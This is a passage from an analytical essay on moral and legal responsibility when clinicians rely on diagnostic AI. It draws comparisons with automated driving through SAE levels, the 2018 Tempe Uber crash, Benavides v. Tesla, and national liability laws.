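The clinician's responsibility depends partly on whether she should have the final say. Funer and Wiesing argue that a physician's professional autonomy differs from a patient's. A patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, because it is her life. A physician has discretion only because it helps her promote the patient's health and well-being while respecting the patient's wishes, and she has no right to recommend something that makes no medical sense. If another arrangement served the patient better, the physician's authority would lose its justification.

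Funer and Wiesing believe that physicians still need this authority, given the limitations of current AI. They set three conditions for exercising it properly:

- The physician has enough information about the AI and its results. She need not understand how it reached each one, but someone must have evaluated the system and its data reliably.
- She has the skills to fit the results into her own reasoning and to explain them to the patient.
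- She is free to depart from the AI's advice for good reasons. Fear of legal consequences could turn advice into something close to a command, and so could a shortage of staff and time.

A radiologist who meets these conditions would do well on most of the test of real control described earlier, but she might still miss the AI's errors.

Suppose an AI becomes more accurate than radiologists at reading a certain kind of scan. On Funer and Wiesing's view, radiologists could not defend their authority over those scans by appealing to tradition or professional status. But a radiologist can use the AI too, so the case for removing her depends on whether the AI does better alone than she does working with it. The answer can vary from one group of scans to another.

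In MASAI, for example, radiologists declined to recall most of the women whose mammograms the AI had ranked in the riskiest 1%. Some of those women may have had cancer, but many others were spared needless tests, so the radiologists' authority over these mammograms was probably worth keeping. Their authority over mammograms the AI has cleared is much less clearly good for patients, since checking these in the invented screening service found very few cancers and led to many needless recalls.

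Accuracy may not settle the matter either, because Funer and Wiesing count the patient's wishes as well as her health. In the patient survey discussed in the previous section, two thirds wanted the doctor's diagnosis to prevail when it differed from the AI's. Some of them might change their minds if they learned that the doctor was more often wrong, but others might still prefer a human reader and accept the extra risk. Funer and Wiesing also leave aside the fair use of scarce resources, which is one of the main reasons to stop having radiologists read mammograms that AI has cleared. Even if reading these mammograms helps the women slightly, radiologists might help other patients much more in the same time.

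If a hospital takes the final say away from the radiologist, it should also take away the responsibility that went with it. The people who chose which scans the AI may decide, and how cautious it should be, made the decision that matters. Leaving the radiologist's name on reports she could not influence would only make her take the blame for their decision.

### Whether anyone is responsible

Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody is morally responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Lang and colleagues describe such a case, the "deferential radiologist", in which a radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant but an AI reports with high confidence that it is benign. The AI is more accurate than the radiologist and may have been right several times before when they disagreed. He defers to it and does not recommend the biopsy he would have recommended without it. The tumour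 is malignant, and the patient dies.

Andreas Matthias's argument about learning machines would apply here. As Lang and colleagues reconstruct it, people are responsible for what such a machine does only if they can sufficiently control and predict it. Nobody could in this case, so by this argument nobody is responsible for the AI's mistake about the tumour. Matthias thought we must either accept such gaps in responsibility or do without the machines.

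Responsibility may not require the developer to predict each error. The developer could not predict that the AI would misdiagnose this tumour, but could measure how often it misdiagnoses tumours and in which patients. A known error rate is enough to create some duties, such as warning hospitals about it. According to Giubilini, Matthias imagined a system for diagnosing lung cancer that misses few cancers but gives more false alarms, and thought that nobody would be responsible for the resulting distress and expense. But somebody chose that trade-off when designing the system, and can be asked to defend it.

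Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for what weapons do, so armies should not use weapons for which nobody is responsible. The same reasoning implies that the hospital in the missed cancer case should not use the AI. Not using it would have saved this patient, but if the AI really is more accurate, other patients would die so that there was always somebody to blame, and few patients would choose that.

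#### Those who deny the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea that AI creates a responsibility gap. Danaher summarizes his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people who are responsible for it, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then our demand for somebody to blame was a mistake, and there is still no gap. For the deferential radiologist, this means asking why he relied on the AI and why the hospital bought it. If they had good reasons, the patient's death was a terrible misfortune for which no one is to blame.

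*Mele's Digital Zygote* argues that this view is too complacent about developers. Penalising the designers afterwards is fair only if the harm can be attributed to the network they built, and the network's opacity makes that hard to establish. Correcting the network is sensible but does not stop companies from releasing unsafe products. These objections show that it may be difficult to find out who was responsible, but someone may still have been.

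Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that responsibility gaps may exist but asks when they would occur. He defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what a system does because the system is autonomous. An engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is plainly to blame if it injures someone, even though she could not predict what it would do. The system's autonomy therefore does not excuse carelessness or malice. Likewise, there is no gap when an AI misdiagnoses a tumour if its developer never tested it on tumours of that type, or if the radiologist ignored a warning about them.

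In the remaining cases, everyone took proper care, and it is hard to see what difference the AI's autonomy makes. If the radiologist had relied on a laboratory test with an excellent record and the test had been wrong, his care would excuse him just as it does with the AI, and nobody would call that a responsibility gap.

Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would be less troubling than people fear. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. They disagree partly about what the term means, since under Königs's definition a gap can exist even if nobody wants a person to blame. The patient's family will be troubled whatever we call the situation, but they may want an explanation and help more than someone to blame.

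Giubilini's account explains much of the disagreement. People who deny that there is a gap, because the doctor is still responsible, must mean that the doctor is answerable, and he can answer by explaining that he used a tool more accurate than his own judgement. Those who see a gap must have in mind a standard that nobody met, perhaps a minimum level of diagnostic accuracy that patients can expect. If such a standard exists, meeting it may require more staff and money, which is a matter for the health system. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also proposes replacing the single idea of a gap with two more precise ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

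#### Those who would take responsibility

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility for AI's harms rather than too little, because everyone who helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, like the blameless lorry driver. He draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do something we had a reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Someone who caused a death they had a duty to guard against can no longer prevent it, so the next best thing is to face the family, and shrugging the death off as bad luck would be a further wrong.

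By this test, the radiologist, the hospital and several of the developer's staff must all answer for the missed cancer. They can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care, but they still owe the family an account. Kiener accepts that holding so many people answerable creates practical difficulties. The family could receive many statements of regret without a clear explanation, so someone would have to coordinate the responses.

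In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener assumed that gaps do exist and asked whether people could fill them just by declaring that they take responsibility. Lang and colleagues build on this idea. They accept that the deferential radiologist is not to blame for everything that went wrong, and identify four duties that the AI's opacity makes it hard for anyone to fulfil. They want the people involved to take these on voluntarily:

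| Gap | What somebody should do | Who should take it on | For the missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee where the AI will fail and prevent harm | Developers | Look for kinds of tumour that the AI wrongly calls benign |
| Explanatory | Explain the result to the patient | Hospital and clinicians | Explain why the radiologist trusted the AI over his own suspicion |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for the harm and help to repair it | Hospital and clinicians | Apologise, and help with the family's losses |
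| Corrective | Prevent the error from recurring | Developers | Use the case to improve the model |

Lang and colleagues argue that blameless people should take responsibility because they all chose to make or use a system whose errors they could not fully understand, knowing that some patients would suffer. They borrow philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", in which a person must choose between a heroic act and one that is wrong but not blameworthy. In their view, refusing to take responsibility would be wrong but not blameworthy.

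The list of tasks is useful, but the theory behind it seems needlessly complicated. Testing a medical product for errors is an ordinary duty of the company that sells it, not a heroic act. An apology from the radiologist is not heroic either if Kiener is right that he owes one. Calling these acts voluntary could make it easier for a company to decline them. The corrective gap is also smaller than Lang and colleagues suggest. Developers may be unable to say why the AI misread this tumour, but they can retrain it, test it on similar tumours, and warn hospitals if it still fails.

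#### Danaher's defence of some gaps

Danaher thinks that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some decisions are tragic, meaning that two moral obligations conflict and we can meet one only by failing the other. His example is a physician who has time to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that no real conflict exists, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the consequences. Handing it to a machine can spare everyone some of the psychological and moral burden, but only if we do not then insist on finding a person to blame. Danaher accepts that badly designed systems could make matters worse.

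The deferential radiologist does not face a choice of this kind, because a correct diagnosis would have met all his obligations. He and the AI reached different conclusions, and he believed the wrong one. Danaher's argument fits better where software sorts a worklist and two patients both need an urgent reading. Letting the software set the order could spare a radiologist from deciding who waits. But somebody must still decide what the software should prioritize, and patients can reasonably expect that person to explain the choice. Sparing the radiologist this decision is a good reason not to blame her for the order of the list, but it does little to excuse anyone else.

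### Duties the clinician can keep

Keeping a duty and deserving blame for a bad outcome can come apart. Ferlito, Segers and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, note that we hold parents accountable for damage their child causes, even if they could not have foreseen it. A radiologist can likewise have continuing duties to her patients without being to blame for everything the AI gets wrong. The following duties seem fair if her hospital makes it possible to fulfil them:

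| Duty | When she deserves blame |
|---|---|
| Read the scans assigned to her with proper care | She had enough time and did not look properly |
| Use the AI only for suitable patients | She knew its limits, or ignored training that covered them |
| Take disagreements with the AI seriously | She dismissed its result, or gave up her own finding, without thinking about it |
| Report suspected errors | She noticed a pattern of errors and kept quiet |
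| Explain a missed cancer to the patient | She refused to explain, or concealed what had happened |

None of these duties requires her to guarantee that the AI is right. They are also more specific than a half share of the responsibility, which may matter if equal sharing produced poor results in Liu and Wu's experiment because people did not know what was expected of them.

To be blamed for the missed cancer itself, the radiologist must also have had a realistic chance of catching the AI's error and have failed through some fault of her own. A radiologist with time to search the image, good information about the AI's weaknesses and freedom to overrule it may deserve most of the blame if she signs without looking. One who must read a mammogram every 16 seconds deserves much less, though she should tell her managers that the pace is unsafe. A radiologist deserves none for a cancer on a scan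 that the AI cleared without showing her, unless she helped to choose or run the system.

The deferential radiologist is harder to judge. He had noticed the danger and could have recommended a biopsy, so he had more control than someone who saw nothing. If the AI was usually right in disagreements over tumours like this one, deferring to it was reasonable. If its good record came mostly from easier cases, and he knew this or could easily have found out, he should have asked for a second opinion or a biopsy.

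Either way, the clinician should speak to the family. Lang and colleagues suggest an apology that ends "I am sorry to have failed in that charge." If he had good reason to trust the AI, he would by saying this admit to a failure that was not his. He could instead say that he had suspected cancer, that he relied on a system that is usually more accurate than he is, and that he is sorry it was wrong. The hospital should then tell the family what it knew about the system's errors when it decided to use the system.

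## How control and responsibility are divided in automated driving

Lawton and colleagues compared the clinician to a driver who has to take over from a self-driving system at the last moment. Some drivers do face this situation, and engineers, courts and legislators have worked out in some detail what such a driver must do and who else should be held responsible when she fails.

### The six levels

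SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the usual scale in a document called J3016. Three questions separate its six levels.

| Level | Who steers and brakes? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over when the system fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | The driver is already in control |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver, immediately |
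| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Driver, after a request |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System, by bringing the car to a safe stop |
| 5: full automation | System, in all conditions | System | System |

Fernández Llorca (2021) points out in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* that a level describes a particular feature rather than the whole car. A car may have a Level 3 system for motorways and only Level 1 cruise control elsewhere. At every level, a person chooses the destination.

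The change from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for responsibility. A Level 2 system can steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, she may look away as long as she responds to the system's requests to intervene.

Fernández Llorca suggests that drivers should be fully responsible at Levels 1 and 2, share responsibility at Level 3, and have none at Levels 4 and 5. This division doesn't follow from the definitions of the levels, which describe who performs each task and impose no requirements on anyone. A driver may have the job of supervising a system whose maker has made supervision harder than necessary.

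Every system below Level 5 has an operating domain, which is the set of conditions its maker designed it for and, where the law requires approval, a regulator approved. These conditions may include road type, speed, weather and time of day. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that German authorities approved in 2021, at first worked only on suitable motorways at up to 60 km/h. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state at the edge of its domain. Some Level 2 systems keep working outside their domain, so the driver has to know not to use them there.

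### What happens in a takeover

Suppose that a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) while the person in the driver's seat reads her messages. A takeover request then goes roughly as follows:

1. The system detects that it will soon leave its operating domain, perhaps because the motorway is ending, or that something has failed.
2. It shows a warning and adds a sound or a vibration.
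3. The driver puts down her phone, looks up, and moves her hands and feet to the controls.
4. She works out where the other vehicles are and why the system wants her to drive.
5. She steers or brakes, and the system hands over control.
6. If she does nothing, the system makes the warning more insistent and eventually stops the car.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, specifies the timing when the system asks the driver to take over. The warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop the car. It may begin stopping sooner after a severe failure, and it must brake for an imminent collision.

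Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to take back control. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or another device took longer. Many of these experiments used urgent situations, which make people react faster. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) gave 26 drivers in a simulator no reason to hurry, some took more than 25 seconds.

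Drivers also may not drive well immediately after taking over from the automation. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

| Event | Time | Distance at 30 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| One second of travel | 1 s | 30 m |
| Average takeover in experiments | 2.7 s | 81 m |
| Latest point for a more insistent warning | 4 s | 120 m |
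| Earliest normal start of an automatic stop | 10 s | 300 m |
| Slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 25.7 s | 771 m |
| Steering becomes steady | 35–40 s | 1,050–1,200 m |

If the driver never responds to the system's request to take over, the car travels 300 metres before it starts to slow down. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, takes another 113 metres. The system must therefore control the car for more than 400 metres after the request.

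A Level 2 driver isn't guaranteed ten seconds to take over, because she should already be watching the road. In June 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. At 30 metres a second, the car would travel less than 30 metres before impact, but an average driver would need 81 metres just to take over.

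The finding doesn't establish some critics' suspicion that Tesla wanted Autopilot off at the moment of impact so that it could blame the driver, and Tesla's own crash statistics count any crash in which Autopilot was on within the last five seconds. Where NHTSA had video, the hazard would have been visible for an average of eight seconds, or 240 metres at motorway speed, so the finding doesn't mean that the drivers had only a second to act. An attentive driver could usually have avoided the crash, but one who was waiting for the system to alert her could not.

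It is unclear whether it was reasonable to expect drivers to stay attentive. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, concluding that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. By then, Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Uber hoped eventually to run the system without drivers, but during testing a safety driver had to watch the road and intervene when necessary, much like a driver at Level 2.

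The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash and found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and failed to predict her path correctly. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings.

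With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. It did not respond for another second, because Uber had built in a delay to keep false alarms from causing sudden braking. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

Vasquez had a television talent show streaming on her phone, and the NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the journey looking down. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The distances support this, since a driver who took 2.7 seconds to react would have had more than 50 metres left, and hard braking from that speed takes about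 30 metres. But a person might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did because it was dark.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and a failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It could have checked on its drivers by reviewing video from inside the cars but rarely did.

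The consequences were much less evenly spread. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez deserved a good deal of blame, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it. But Uber chose to have one person watch a car that mostly drove itself, and it could have foreseen that her attention would drift. Writers on the moral crumple zone understandably return to this case often.

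### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury has since divided the blame for a crash numerically. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

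McGee settled with the plaintiffs, so only Tesla was on trial in August 2025. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists while arguing against them:

- Geofencing, which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road.
- A camera to check that he was paying attention.
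- Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it gives a misleading impression of what the system can do, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, instead emphasised in a podcast transcript attached to the motion that the car's vision system had detected the parked vehicle but that the car neither warned McGee nor braked.

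Both accounts could be true, and Tesla could bear some responsibility even if its version is correct. To show that it had taken care, Tesla cited evidence in its motion that its engineers had considered whether drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. This also means that Tesla foresaw the kind of misuse that occurred, which largely meets the knowledge condition.

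The control condition is harder. Geofencing seems the strongest of the three proposals, since it only requires that the system not work outside its operating domain. Automatic braking for objects beside the road could make cars brake for hazards that aren't there, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out. Without Autopilot, McGee might still have looked for his phone, even knowing that he had to steer the car himself. But if he believed that Autopilot would prevent a crash, as Electrek reports, he might have behaved differently without it.

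#### From percentages to dollars

The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, and Tesla had to pay only its share of that amount.

| | Jury's valuation | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
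| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

The percentages therefore account for less than a fifth of the award. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant, and the jury imposed them only on Tesla.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the award in February 2026 because the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

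How much Tesla owes depends largely on which figure the court treats as the compensation. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If that means the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the $200 million punitive award is within it. Tesla's main request is to pay nothing, but it also argues that the cap should be based on the $42.57 million it has to pay in compensation. That would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million and the total to about $170 million. Otherwise, it argues, a company that was 1% responsible for $300,000 of harm would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to no more than the compensation it owes, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

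The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, wants the court to rule out punitive damages altogether, partly because the jury found McGee mainly at fault. This argument confuses Tesla's share of responsibility for the crash, which the jury's percentages describe, with how badly Tesla behaved, which punitive damages depend on. A company could play a small part in a crash and still have behaved outrageously.

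Tesla's better complaint is that the jury may have been punishing it for what it did after the crash. Cummings thought the punitive damages were for covering up crash data. Electrek reports that the judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after a researcher recovered data the company had said did not exist. That misconduct was serious, but it cannot have contributed to the crash. According to Tesla's motion, the judge had ruled the data evidence irrelevant to punitive damages.

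The victims in this case were bystanders, which made a large difference. Marquette University Law School notes that if McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla himself, a finding that he was 67% responsible would have left him with nothing in most US states. The same carelessness by a carmaker can therefore cost it millions of dollars if a bystander is injured, but nothing if the injured person is a driver who was mostly at fault.

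Whether the driver pressed the accelerator is likely to matter in other cases too. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Model 3 that crashed into a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

### What the law says about drivers and makers

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while an authorised self-driving feature is on. She is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, rather than bearing a percentage of the blame. If the car speeds or runs a red light, she has committed no offence. She must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Her immunity ends if the car signals her to take over and she has not done so by the end of the warning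 period.

An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the software developer, is responsible for the driving instead. It faces regulatory penalties, such as fines or the loss of its authorisation, rather than a conviction for dangerous driving. It may commit a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives false information. A licensed operator has similar duties for journeys without a user-in-charge. An injured person doesn't have to work out who was at fault, because a 2018 law makes the insurer pay first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

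Most of this is not yet in operation. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. It must first settle the safety principles for authorising vehicles. The Act requires these principles to aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". They were still a draft in September 2026, when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) asked for clearer definitions and objective measures. Without such definitions and measures, it will be hard to tell whether a company has met the standard.

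Driverless taxis come under a separate permit scheme. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants the permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The committee would prefer Transport for London to grant them itself.

Germany has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017. The driver may turn her attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals her to or when the need is obvious. A 2021 law allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. A "technical supervisor" must be able to switch such a vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. At both levels, the vehicle's registered keeper is liable to victims even if the keeper did nothing wrong, and the keeper's insurer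 pays. The insurer can then pursue the maker if the vehicle was defective.

A draft traffic law in China would make the carmaker liable for violations and crashes while a Level 3 system is active, according to *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026).

| | Who answers while the system drives | When the person in the car must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
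| Britain | Authorised entity or licensed operator, with the insurer paying victims first | When the car asks her to take over | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Germany | Keeper, through an insurer, and the driver if she was careless | At Level 3, on request or when the need is obvious | In force since 2017 (Level 3) and 2021 (Level 4) |
| China | Carmaker, at Level 3 | Not settled | Draft, August 2026 |

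The German rule requires more of a Level 3 driver than the British one. She can be at fault for ignoring an obvious problem even if the system never issued a takeover request, so she must keep paying some attention. A British user-in-charge has more certainty, but a driver who takes over after ten seconds becomes responsible for the driving while her steering may still be unsteady. A court could allow for this when deciding whether she drove carefully.

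None of these rules for Level 3 and above would have protected McGee, because Autopilot was a Level 2 system and he was the driver throughout. The British Act does allow the government to restrict misleading marketing terms, which is relevant to the plaintiffs' complaint about the name "Autopilot".

### Who should answer, morally

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin consider the responsibility of both manufacturers and users. They worry that full liability would drive manufacturers out of the market. If autonomous cars would save lives, keeping them off the road would lead to avoidable deaths. They therefore favour limiting manufacturers' liability, but not so much that manufacturers lose their reason to improve their cars.

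Tesla and its supporters rely on much the same argument. It depends on the claim that liability would stop companies from making safer cars, and there is some evidence against this. Fully driverless passenger services already operate in several American and Chinese cities, as the London Assembly Transport Committee notes, although their operators have no driver to share the blame with. The argument is also weaker for punitive damages, since a company can avoid them by behaving decently. Tesla replies that it did behave decently and was still ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

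Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think that holding users responsible for failing to intervene is fair only if an ordinary person could be expected to notice the danger and prevent the crash. People who are not driving soon stop paying attention, so this expectation will often be unrealistic. A duty to intervene would also stop people who are blind or too frail to drive from using automated cars, though they may have the most to gain.

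Anyone who uses an autonomous car exposes other people to a small risk. But all users do this, and luck determines which of them is in a car that kills someone. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin conclude that users should share the burden, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

A common fund is a fair way to pay for crashes that careful people could not have prevented. It is less suitable when somebody was careless, as McGee was, because he added to the risk that every user takes. Payment also doesn't give a bereaved family an explanation, which the company would still have to provide.

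Sven Nyholm, one of the philosophers behind the case of the deferential radiologist, pays more attention to who supervises the car. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he accepts that an automated car is a limited kind of agent, since it pursues goals and responds to its surroundings. But people set its goals, and it pursues them under their supervision and authority. Nyholm compares this to a collaboration in which the human is the senior partner. To find out who is responsible, we should ask who supervises the car, who can stop it and who can change how it behaves.

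The driver of a Level 2 car supervises the journey and can stop it at any time, but in a driverless car the people who monitor the system's performance and update it are better candidates for responsibility. Both roles can exist together. In its motion, Tesla says it "continually reviews Autopilot data" to improve safety, so by Nyholm's test it was supervising Autopilot too, over thousands of journeys rather than one. This supports the jury's decision to hold both McGee and Tesla responsible, but it doesn't help decide whether McGee's share should be 67% or, say, 50%.

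### How people assign blame

Jurors may have their own tendencies in assigning blame, which Awad and colleagues tested in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who could override the primary driver. In some cases the machine was the primary driver and a human was the secondary driver, and in others these roles were reversed.

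When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as when the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues inferred that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars. They warned that juries might set the standards for shared control too low, and suggested that national laws might do better.

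McGee's 67% share of the fault in Benavides fits this pattern, but it isn't good evidence of bias. McGee was speeding and looking for his phone, while the people judged in the experiment were only briefly described. The jury also judged a company with a history of decisions and public statements, and it reacted strongly, awarding $200 million in punitive damages.

A better reason to want rules made in advance is that juries decide one case at a time, usually years after the crash, and many cases never reach them because the parties settle. The Benavides trial came more than six years after Benavides died. A regulator could have decided before then whether a carmaker may let drivers use a Level 2 system on roads the system was not designed for.

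## Comparing image diagnosis with driving

Making rules for diagnostic AI in advance, as Britain is doing for cars, requires a way to describe how much a system does on its own. Medical imaging has no agreed scale like J3016, but several writers have adapted the driving levels to it. Rubens, then a technology executive at Philips Healthcare, made an early suggestion of this kind in *Self-driving doctors?* (2017). Limits on the types of scan and patient would replace a car's operating domain, and a doctor's review and approval would replace the driver's supervision.

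### Levels for radiology and dentistry

Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, some of whom work for the imaging AI company DeepTek, proposed six levels of autonomy for radiology in *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2022). Shujaat added a view of who is accountable at each level in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026).

| Level | Radiology | Dentistry | Mainly accountable, according to Shujaat |
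|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Radiologist does everything by hand | Dentist does everything | Clinician |
| 1 | Digital tools store and adjust images | AI marks findings or fills in charts | Clinician |
| 2 | AI sorts cases, radiologist approves every diagnosis | AI recommends, dentist approves or rejects | Clinician |
| 3 | AI diagnoses alone under set conditions, with a radiologist available outside them | AI carries out a task that the dentist starts and can interrupt | Clinician and system |
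| 4 | AI diagnoses alone and asks for help with complex cases | AI runs several steps, dentist checks at set points | Institutions, jointly |
| 5 | AI does everything from image to report | AI does everything in one narrow setting | Institutions and regulators |

Shujaat treats Level 3 as the turning point because the AI then begins to act and not just advise. A "system" cannot literally share responsibility, so the company behind it would have to take that share. Shujaat also assigns a level to each function rather than to the whole product. In dental implant surgery, software that outlines the jaw for the dentist's approval is at Level 2, while the robot that guides the drill is at Level 3. Nobody has yet tested whether different people would assign the same levels.

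Papers define the levels of automation differently. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* uses "conditional automation" for Level 3, but *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* uses it for Level 2, where AI separates normal scans from abnormal ones and a radiologist validates the results. A hospital that buys a "Level 3" product should therefore ask which scale the label refers to.

Three arrangements from earlier sections show the difficulty. The placements are a matter of judgement.

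| Arrangement | Radiology level | Dental level | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, where an AI score set the number of readers | 2 | 2 for the marks, at least 3 for choosing the number of readers | The AI did not decide any recall but removed most second readings |
| Vara's AI, which may clear mammograms alone | 4 for cleared scans | 4 for cleared scans | Radiologists still read all the other scans |
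| LumineticsCore, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease | 4 or 5 | 5 | It looks for one disease in one type of photograph |

MASAI looks like Level 2 because radiologists made the recall decisions, but no clinician approved the AI's choice between one reader and two. Shujaat gives each function its own level, which captures this difference better than a single level for the whole system.

With Vara's product, the level of automation depends on the scan. When the AI clears a mammogram, no radiologist stands by the way a driver does in a Level 3 car. Another question on Shujaat's checklist is whether a system can change "the clinical environment". The answer could be no, because a normal report changes nothing in the patient's body, but the report does end the search for cancer.

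*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* classes LumineticsCore, under its old name IDx-DR, as fully automated, whereas Zhu and colleagues place it below their top level. Level 5 on the driving scale requires a system to work in all conditions, so LumineticsCore could not qualify. The cardiovascular paper suggests grading systems by who monitors them and responds to problems, whether they have a back-up, and where the hospital uses them. Those facts would help more in assigning responsibility than a number from 0 to 5.

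### The two fields compared

| | Driving | Image diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds | Usually longer, unless the workload prevents it |
| When an error shows | Usually at once | False alarms after further tests, misses after months or years |
| Second look | Rarely possible | Usually possible, since the image remains |
| Who bears the physical risk | People in the car and others on the road | The patient |
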